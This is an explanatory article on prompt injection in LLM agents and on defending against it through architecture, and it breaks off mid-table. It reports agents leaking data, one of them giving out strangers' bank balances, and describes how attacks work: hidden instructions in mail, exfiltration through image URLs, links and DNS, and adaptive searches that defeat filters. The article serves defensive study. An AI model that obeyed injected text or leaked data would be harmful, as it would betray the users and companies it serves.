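# Security by architecture for LLM applications: access control, memory isolation and routing compared with output filtering

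## What an LLM application consists of and how prompt injection works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small unit (a token) at a time. An LLM application surrounds the model with ordinary code that gathers the text the model will read, interprets the model's output and acts on it in other systems. Customer service chatbots, coding agents and mail assistants are all built this way. They are also all vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

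Developers can respond to prompt injection in two ways. They can filter text to try to catch attacks in the input or harmful results in the output. They can also restrict what the surrounding software will do, so that a model under an attacker's influence can cause only limited damage. This second approach, security by architecture, takes most of its ideas from 1970s work on computers shared by many people.

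### The parts of an office assistant

An office assistant for one employee might read her mail, the company's shared files and the web, and be able to send mail and pay invoices. It is built around a model, which the company probably rents from a provider. Anything the model should take into account must be in its context window, the text the application sends each time it calls the model. That text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for and that it should pay only the invoices the user asks it to pay. The user's request comes next.

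A model cannot open a file or pay an invoice on its own, so the application offers it tools. A tool is a function, such as one that searches a mailbox, fetches a web page or sends a message. The application gives the model a description of what each tool does and what arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in the arguments.

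Other parts of the application bring in text or check it. Retrieval searches a document collection, here the shared files, for passages and pastes them into the context window. A memory store keeps notes from one session for later ones, such as that the user likes to settle bills on Fridays. An attacker who plants a note there can steer those later sessions. An input filter checks text before it reaches the main model, and an output filter checks what the main model produces. Filters are often models themselves and have the same kinds of weaknesses.

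### One request through the loop

An agent is an application that takes several steps on its own, choosing each one based on the last. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's working cycle into six steps. First, the prompts arrive. The application may then retrieve documents, and the model may reason about a plan. Next, the model generates a tool call, the environment executes it, and the result goes back into the context. The cycle then repeats from the retrieval step.

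Suppose the user asks the office assistant to pay this month's invoice from the printer supplier and to let Dana in accounts know. The application assembles the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request, and calls the model. The model returns a tool call to search the mailbox for the supplier's messages. So far, the model has only produced text. The application's code parses that text, finds the matching function and runs the search with the user's mail credentials. It then adds the supplier's message to the context window and calls the model again. The second tool call is for a payment, with an amount and an account number that the model has copied from the message. The application contacts the bank to make the payment. The third tool call sends the note to Dana. On the fourth call, the model writes a reply to the user with no tool call, so the loop ends.

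The model only proposes a transfer, and no money moves until the application's code contacts the bank. Before that happens, the application can run a policy check, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses each call by fixed rules. Much of security by architecture depends on this separation between proposing a call and executing it.

From the second round on, though, the context window also held text that an outsider had written, and the account number came from that text. Wang and colleagues count the system prompt and the user's request as trusted input, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as partly trusted. Retrieved files that outside partners can edit deserve less trust than that. Developers put textual markers between the parts of the context, but the model processes them all as a single sequence, with no difference in privilege.

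### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. The programmer Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence, would instead follow a command inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole because developers were already building products by appending user input to a prewritten prompt. This form of the attack, in which the attacker types into the application, is called direct injection.

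In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the application will retrieve it, without interacting with the application directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications. They listed web pages, code repositories, documents and email as carriers. With email, an attacker can send the text to a victim instead of waiting for a search to retrieve it. They were already worried about personal assistants that read and send email and hold private data.

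The office assistant is of that kind, and the indirect form matters far more for it. The user already has the right to do everything the assistant can do, so she has nothing to gain by attacking it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a very similar mail and calendar assistant. An outsider does have something to gain, and needs only her address. The attack might arrive in a message that looks like a routine supplier notice but contains a passage, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice, telling the assistant to find certain files and mail them to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application puts the message into the context window. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, its next output is a tool call that she never asked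 for. Unless something stops it, the application executes that call with her credentials.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not distinguish direct from indirect injection in their terminology, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a user can paste an attacker's text into her own request without knowing what it contains. The distinction is still useful because it helps a reviewer identify who the attacker could be.

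The underlying failure can occur without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated a mail client using the model Phi-3-medium. They instructed the model to summarise some messages and never to act on requests inside them. One message was a friendly note from a colleague about a team event, asking the recipient to reply with a confirmation. The model issued a call to send the confirmation.

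### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program builds its query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder, the database works out the query's structure, and the visitor's text then goes into the placeholder as a value, so it cannot become a command whatever it contains.

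Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. But he also relayed a report that an OpenAI model of the time already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injection through the input field still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the then-current architecture.

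Natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. "Please send the figures to Ms Ortiz" is an order when the user types it but only content when it appears in a forwarded message, even though the words are identical. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that the model only ever predicts the next token and does not treat instructions separately.

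Zverev and colleagues turned this into something measurable. They treat a model g as a function of two arguments, a task s and data d, and take a small extra request x, the probe. Their separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

the average difference D between the model's behaviour with the probe among the data and its behaviour with the probe among the instructions. A model that simply joins its two inputs together behaves identically in both cases and scores zero. In practice the researchers looked for a telltale word. One task was to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe in it asked what people call a group of crows. If "murder" turned up in the answer, the model had carried out the probe when it should only have analysed it. Across 9,160 such items no model reached a high score. Careful prompting and further training either helped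 little or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the point about the lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data is less dated. Some newer designs try to add this separation. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of data, the numerical vectors that stand for its tokens, so that data and instructions are represented differently. Separation scores improved even without special safety training. But the model still has to learn what the difference means, so it is less likely to obey an injected command but still could, whereas a parameterised query rules this out. Models often ignore injected text. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, which is enough to justify controls outside it.

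David C would think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than compare prompt injection with code injection. In older security writing, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges on their behalf. On this view, the designer should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should put non-LLM safeguards around those tools.

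### Unauthorised actions, leaks and the older security vocabulary

A prompt injection can make an office assistant take a harmful action, such as paying a fraudulent invoice, or leak information, such as emailing a confidential plan to a stranger. Paying the invoice violates integrity, which requires that nobody change data or trigger an action without authority. Emailing the plan violates confidentiality, which requires that information reach only the people entitled to it.

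Integrity and confidentiality need separate controls. A rule that payments may go only to approved suppliers blocks the fraudulent invoice but does not protect the confidential plan. A leak can also hide inside an action the user requested. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks for a reply to an outside message, in which hidden text makes the assistant look up additional sensitive material and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. All 41 defence papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues protect integrity, but only 17 also protect confidentiality. None protects availability, the third classical security property, which an attacker violates by giving the assistant endless work. A misleading summary harms the user without any tool call that a policy check could refuse.

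Three further ideas come from the 1970s. A reference monitor is a component that checks every access against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force about machines on which a malicious user could run his own programs. In an LLM application, the policy check on tool calls serves as the reference monitor. Complete mediation requires this check to cover every access. For the office assistant, that includes fetching a web page, since the requested address can carry private data out. Least privilege means granting only the access the current task needs, so an assistant that is summarising mail should not have access to the payment tool. Complete mediation and least privilege both appear in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information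 in Computer Systems* (1975).

Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by adding protections after it was built. That view seems too strict for agents, at least for installation, because Narisetty and colleagues describe two recent monitors that attach to an existing agent without changing its internals. It is harder to say whether such monitors can withstand a determined attacker.

### How AgentDojo works

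Most published claims about defences for agents rely on one test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments, each with its own data, tools and two lists of tasks. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same environment is a security case.

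| Environment | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Mail, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Hotels, flights, restaurants, car rental | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transfers, statements, bills | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The office assistant is roughly the workspace and banking rows combined. To run a case, the test program places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of a message that the agent will open while doing the user task. The agent then works through its loop, and afterwards ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether the money was transferred or the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent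 might fool the judge too.

The test produces three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user task correctly and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a utility figure. A defence that refused every tool call would bring attacks to zero, but the agent could no longer do tasks that need tools. A weak agent can also have a low attack success rate. When Narisetty and colleagues ran a subset of the cases on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with no defence, attacks succeeded in 58% of Slack cases, 19% of banking cases and none of the workspace cases. To check the zero, they read a trace in which the user had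 asked about her appointments on a certain day and the injection was in a calendar entry. The agent read the injection, ignored it and answered the question. The tasks in that subset mostly involved reading and summarising, and the small model did not switch from answering to acting, so the result does not show that a stronger agent would be safe in the same workspace cases.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and an attacker using email can make many. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a different test in which attackers adapted as they went. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred.

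Wang and colleagues criticise AgentDojo and similar tests because the user's request usually spells out everything the agent must do. Real users also make requests like "do what the attached checklist says", which require the agent to take direction from what it reads. Defences that cut the agent off from such content lose little utility on the benchmark but may lose a lot in an office, so their benchmark scores probably overstate how useful the agent remains.

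AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs on 13 models from six providers. The test has also grown. The US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, and the UK government's evaluation suite includes that version as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task pairings. Attack success rates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from different sets of cases.

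## Listing what the application reads, holds and can send

A designer who assumes that some injection will succeed needs to know what it could reach. The designer can find out by listing every source of text that can enter the context window, every private data set or sensitive system the application can use, and every way the application can send data out or change something. This requires knowledge of the application's code, its settings and the accounts it logs in with, but not of attack techniques.

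### Drawing up the lists

The reviewer notes beside each source who could have written its text. Often, more people can write to a source than its name suggests. For example, anyone on the internet can write to a customer database if a form on the company's website feeds it. The application also reads tool descriptions, and when a tool comes from another supplier, that supplier wrote the description.

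The list of private data should cover everything the application's credentials give access to, which is usually more than its tasks require. A login that lets the office assistant find one invoice normally lets it read the whole mailbox, including password reset emails. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, adds that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining what the agent is allowed to do there.

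The ways an application can send data out are the hardest to list completely. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts any tool that can make a web request as one, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link. When a chat window displays an image, the user's browser automatically requests it from whatever address the model wrote, and that address can contain private data. A link works the same way once the user clicks it. A less obvious route is the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, where a computer looks up a website's name before contacting it. The lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the name alone can carry data out even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site.

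Messages to other agents also belong on the list. An assistant that deals with a supplier's agent could disclose a secret in an ordinary sentence, which a check on web addresses would not catch. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce article on commerce between agents, reports that during testing an agent called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing.

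For the office assistant, the lists might look like this.

| List | Entry | Who could write to it, what it contains, or where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer |
| Reads | The request | The user, and the author of anything she pastes in |
| Reads | Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who has her address |
| Reads | Shared files | Colleagues, and outside partners with edit rights |
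| Reads | Web pages | Anyone |
| Reads | Memory store | The assistant, working from anything it has read |
| Holds | Mailbox | Correspondence, contracts, password resets |
| Holds | Shared files | Plans, prices, staff records |
| Holds | Bank access | The company's money and its statements |
| Holds | Memory store and current conversation | The user's habits and recent requests |
| Can send or change | Mail | Any address |
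| Can send or change | Payments | Any account |
| Can send or change | Web fetches | Any server, through the address or the DNS lookup |
| Can send or change | Reply on the user's screen | Any server, if the window loads images or she follows a link |
| Can send or change | Memory store | Her later sessions |
| Can send or change | Messages to other agents | None connected yet |

Mail is on all three lists, and the mailbox contains both strangers' text and the company's secrets. The reply on the screen is probably the easiest entry to forget, because it seems to go only to the user. The technical publisher O'Reilly advises sorting an agent's actions by the worst that could happen if each ran when it should not. Here, payments to arbitrary accounts would come first and mail to arbitrary addresses second.

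### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of entries are much more dangerous than others. In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, because there is no private data to steal, the attacker's text never arrives, or the stolen data cannot leave.

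Willison linked to 17 published attacks on real products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. He was more worried about people who assemble their own agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging in tools from different suppliers, because no vendor controls the resulting mix of tools. A single tool can also contain all three elements. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish changes. He advised people who assemble their own agents to avoid combining the three elements at all.

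Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31 of that year, builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
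- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session means a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

Meta's Rule of Two closely resembles the lethal trifecta, but its properties B and C are broader. The lethal trifecta describes data theft, so it does not cover a fraudulent invoice that the office assistant pays. The Rule of Two does, because the bank account is a sensitive system and a payment changes state. This makes Meta's version the better checklist for a reviewer who has to protect integrity as well as confidentiality. It is also more permissive, since it allows all three properties under supervision and lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet with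 no access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every pair of properties "Safe" and the combination of all three "Danger". "Safe" is too strong, because an attacker could still use an agent with only A and C to send spam or deface whatever it can edit, even though the agent has no secrets to leak. Meta is more careful in the text, where it says the rule does not protect against spam, agent mistakes, excessive privileges or misleading answers, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

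The vendor Evoke Security (2025) considers the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objects mainly that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that approval is poorly suited to background processes. Willison, writing about coding agents in 2026, also thinks that "confirmation fatigue is real". The exception for supervised agents therefore protects only as well as the supervision works, and a design that relies on it for every message gains little.

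Counting properties also hides differences of degree. An assistant that can write only to Dana in accounts and one that can write to anybody both have property C, but the second is far more exposed. Evoke Security recommends starting with a full inventory of the workflow, which would record that difference. The Rule of Two is then a quick test to apply to the inventory.

### Removing one element from the office assistant

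The office assistant as designed has all three properties. Meta considers a similar case, a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads an inbox and sends replies, and removes each property in turn. Doing the same with the office assistant shows what it would lose each time.

**Without untrusted content**, Meta's Email-Bot would read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The office assistant would have to give up the open web and any file that outside partners can edit. It could still search colleagues' messages, write to Dana and pay an invoice whose details the user typed in herself. It could not read the printer supplier's invoice, because the supplier is an outsider. The company could add the supplier to a list of approved senders, but anyone who broke into the supplier's mail account could then write to the assistant as an approved sender. An assistant whose job is largely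 to deal with incoming mail could no longer do most of that job.

**Without private data or sensitive systems**, the assistant would lose access to the mailbox, the shared files and the bank. It would then be a web research tool rather than an office assistant, though such a tool can be a good product. Meta describes one that runs its browser in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with none of the user's logged-in sessions, and that tells the user how her data might be shared. Meta's example of Email-Bot in this configuration is a test environment.

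If the assistant could not send data out or change anything itself, it could still read everything, summarise it, draft a reply and prepare a payment. The user would send the reply and release the payment herself. This would take her some time on each one, and the assistant could not finish such work overnight. Smaller ways of sending data out would also have to be blocked, so the assistant's window could not load images from arbitrary addresses, and the assistant could not fetch web addresses it had composed. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses returned by trusted sources. These restrictions would narrow the assistant's web research.

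Meta also accepts a less strict version of this removal, in which the agent may write to trusted recipients without asking. Dana would get her note automatically, while a reply to a new customer would wait for the user's approval. This is better at protecting secrets than at preventing false messages, since an injected instruction could still make the assistant send Dana a fake payment request.

Removing ways to send data seems to sacrifice the least usefulness here. Much of what the user wants from the assistant is reading and drafting, and she would probably want to review payments and outside mail before they went anyway. Other applications will need different restrictions. Meta has an internal coding agent that must change production systems quickly, and waiting for a person at each step would make it too slow. Meta therefore removes untrusted content by filtering what the agent reads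 according to who wrote it.

Splitting the work between sessions would keep more of the functions. One session could research suppliers on the web without access to the mailbox, and another could read mail without being able to send anything. The user would have to transfer results between sessions herself, for example to compare the bank details in a message with those on the supplier's website. The sessions also could not share a memory store, because notes from the web session could bring text from strangers' pages into the mail session, where it would look like the assistant's own writing.

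### Product leaks through public forms

Security researchers have found leaks of this kind in several large products. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection for agents, and they published demonstrations, so their findings are good evidence that the leaks were possible but little evidence of how often criminals exploit them.

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Visitors to a company's website can add details directly to those records through Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms. In September 2025 the firm Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack that starts with text entered in a form's description field. The text stays in the database until an employee asks the agent to process the new lead, and the agent then sends customer data to an outside server.

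Salesforce had a list of web domains that its software could contact, but nobody was checking that Salesforce still owned every domain on it. One had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars, as O'Reilly recounts. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce had deployed patches by September 8, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users, quotes a statement from Noma saying that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on agents.

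In the same weeks, Salesforce made its agents require confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 14 and 25, 2025 present this as protection against prompt injection in general and do not mention ForcedLeak. Such confirmations guard against unwanted changes but would not stop data from leaving in a web request that no one thinks of as an action.

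Public forms were again the entry point in April 2026. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that the firm Capsule Security found data leaks through such forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that both companies issued patches.

Zenity Labs published SalesBleed on September 24, 2026, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the findings. The text again came in through a Web-to-Lead form, and the attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to do anything unusual. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce relied on redaction, which replaces untrusted addresses in the agent's output with a placeholder. PromptArmor explains that the browser then has no image to request and the user has no link to click. This time, Zenity got data out through DNS in a way that evaded the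 redaction. It reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the redaction on August 18.

The list of private data was also incomplete. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but the researchers pointed out that it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. An agent processing one new lead does not need all of that. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the researchers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. The Rule of Two covers state changes like these posts, but the lethal trifecta does not.

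### Leaks through web pages and links

In August 2026 the firm Adversa AI showed that when a user asked xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a hostile web page, the page's author could obtain her chat history, name, approximate location and subscription tier. Input filters missed the attack because the instructions were encrypted. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) attributes the theft to two missing controls. Grok kept no record that the text came from an outside page, and nothing restricted what its internet-connected tool could send out.

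Adversa AI reported that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it is enough to show that Grok could leak chat history. The firm reported the leak to xAI on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. By late August there was no patch or public advisory, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026). Adversa AI recommends recording where text came from and checking any tool call whose arguments derive from fetched content.

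The Microsoft leak of the same month affected Copilot Personal, a consumer product, not the Microsoft 365 Copilot that companies use. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw that needed one click. According to Breached.company, a malicious link could expose data from the Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts a user had connected. The session had no boundary at its start to stop text supplied by the link's creator from running as though the user had typed it. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

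The business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a similar problem earlier in the summer. According to The Next Web, Varonis found a flaw called SearchLeak in Copilot's Enterprise Search that could expose mail, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Varonis wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

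The list of sources needs an entry for everything that can start a task, including such links, with a note of how the application confirms that the user meant it. Many reviewers would leave the links out because they think of the request as the user's own. Other software on the user's computer can also start a request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a July finding by Manifold Security that another browser extension could forge the user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read her mail, documents and calendar.

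### Unread mail in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The leaks closest to the office assistant's situation began with an email. In June 2025 Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a message to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out company data without a click. Loading an image was already a known way to get data out, which Zenity traces back to a demonstration on Bing in June 2023. Aim's head, Itay Ravia, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

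*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published for Cato Networks on December 3, 2026, describes three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee did not need to open the attacker's email. Copilot retrieved it when she made an ordinary request, and data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft patched the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. An entry marked "blocked" on the exit list should therefore record whether someone has tested the block or only read about it.

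*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knows of no affected customers, but that its researchers concluded "too little progress has been made". The complaint seems fair when applied to exits, the routes by which data can leave. Salesforce and Microsoft each closed one, but researchers later found others in the same product, and the agents went on reading strangers' text with access to confidential records. Closing an exit is still a sensible repair, since removing either the strangers' text or the access to confidential records would take away most of what customers pay for. A company building a new assistant can avoid some of these problems by starting with every exit closed and opening only those that a task on its list needs.

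## What input and output filters can and cannot be relied on to stop

Filters can check the mail an assistant reads and the text it writes, and drop whatever they flag. Developers can add a filter without changing the model or the tools, which is probably why so many products start with one. Filters catch a large share of standard attacks with little overhead, but they do much worse against attackers who can study them and try again.

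### How filters work

The simplest filter is a pattern rule, ordinary code that looks for a fixed form, such as a known attack phrase or digits formatted like a card number. It is fast and predictable, but it matches only the forms its author thought of.

A classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags anything above a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models that run agents have. Many can read only 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred words. Anything past that limit goes unchecked unless the application splits long messages into pieces and checks each one.

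A judge is a general-purpose model given a written instruction, for example to decide whether a tool result tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. A judge can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers cannot, but it costs more to run.

An input filter has to detect attempts to steer the model. To catch indirect injection, it must screen every tool result as well as the user's request. An output filter screens the model's reply to the user or the text inside a tool call, and has to detect the harm itself, such as a confidential price in an outgoing message. Most published tests are of input filters, and their results do not apply to output filters.

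### False alarms and missed attacks

A filter can fail by missing an attack or by flagging harmless text. Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because almost everything an office assistant reads is harmless. Suppose one message in a thousand carries an injection, and a filter catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 80 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. On a morning with 40 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 33%.

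Liu measured both kinds of error on the kind of text that agents read. He ran the correct tool calls for every AgentDojo task without a model, so each result was harmless by construction. He then planted AgentDojo's attack texts, ran the same calls again and labelled any result that had changed as injected. He did the same with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service agents, placing the attacks in product names that an outside seller could have written. A third test, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers about code.

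The table shows six of the fifteen filters. The first two columns of figures come from running each filter at its default threshold on harmless AgentDojo results. The other three show the share of attacks caught after Liu set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
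| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

If the filter flags any result a task depends on, the task stops, so the second column is higher than the first wherever there are false alarms. One result that PIGuard flagged, with the highest possible score, only confirmed that a password had been updated.

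PIGuard was the best of the fifteen filters on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data, which its developers published, seems to explain the difference. The data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but it includes 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench only as short standalone prompts. Training on those prompts did not help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with instructions planted in them, led both agent tests, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. Filters seem to do better when their training text has the same form as the text they will screen.

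*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a competing filter, makes a related objection to the very low false alarm rates that some developers publish. For example, PromptSentinel-X's published rate is 0.5%, but it was measured on 465 records from the same collection as its training data.

Liu also tried two mid-sized general models as judges and told them the user's request. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two agent tests, fewer than the best classifiers did. Apart from PIGuard, no filter caught more than 39% of BIPIA's injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. All these detection rates are for attacks written in advance, and Liu treats them as upper bounds.

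Larger models make better judges, but they still trade missed injections against false alarms. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, each a page with an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read. Judging the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections but also flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean pages but missed about a fifth of the injections. The researchers' own small classifier did better than both, with 1.35% false alarms, but they trained and tested it on pages from the same collection, which is the situation Liu warns about.

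### Attackers who adjust to the filter

The strongest evidence against filters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve published defences, including filters, special prompts and extra training. For most of these defences, the reported success rate of fixed sets of attacks had been near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the defences, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

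Researchers attacked the filters with a search program. A model wrote a text, the program ran it against the protected agent in AgentDojo and scored the result, and the model then revised the most promising attempts. The tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo's workspace, Slack and travel environments. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

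Many of the successful texts presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's own task, such as an office procedure to follow when rescheduling a meeting, and contained nothing that looked like an attack. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary business mail.

After each attempt, the search program received the filter's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. Someone emailing a company's assistant would normally see neither, so the 90% figure overstates what a stranger could achieve without that feedback. The difference may be small for filters that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy and read the scores. Keeping the choice of filter secret therefore has some value, but a company should not depend on it.

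PIGuard's 71% also warrants some caution. Liu found that the filter would stop about 60% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks at its default setting, so part of its resistance may come from flagging a large share of all inputs.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, they collectively succeeded in 100% of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search program. Only one participant had to succeed for a scenario to count, so the result does not mean that a typical person would succeed every time. It does show that a large, motivated crowd could defeat every defence tested.

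Two of the twelve defences used more inventive detection methods. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text, then flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the call presumably came from the untrusted text. The researchers got past Data Sentinel in every case. Their attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when they had no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when they did.

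Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test a year later with their own classifier in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their attack program began with an injection from a real website and revised it for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with filter |
|---|---|---|
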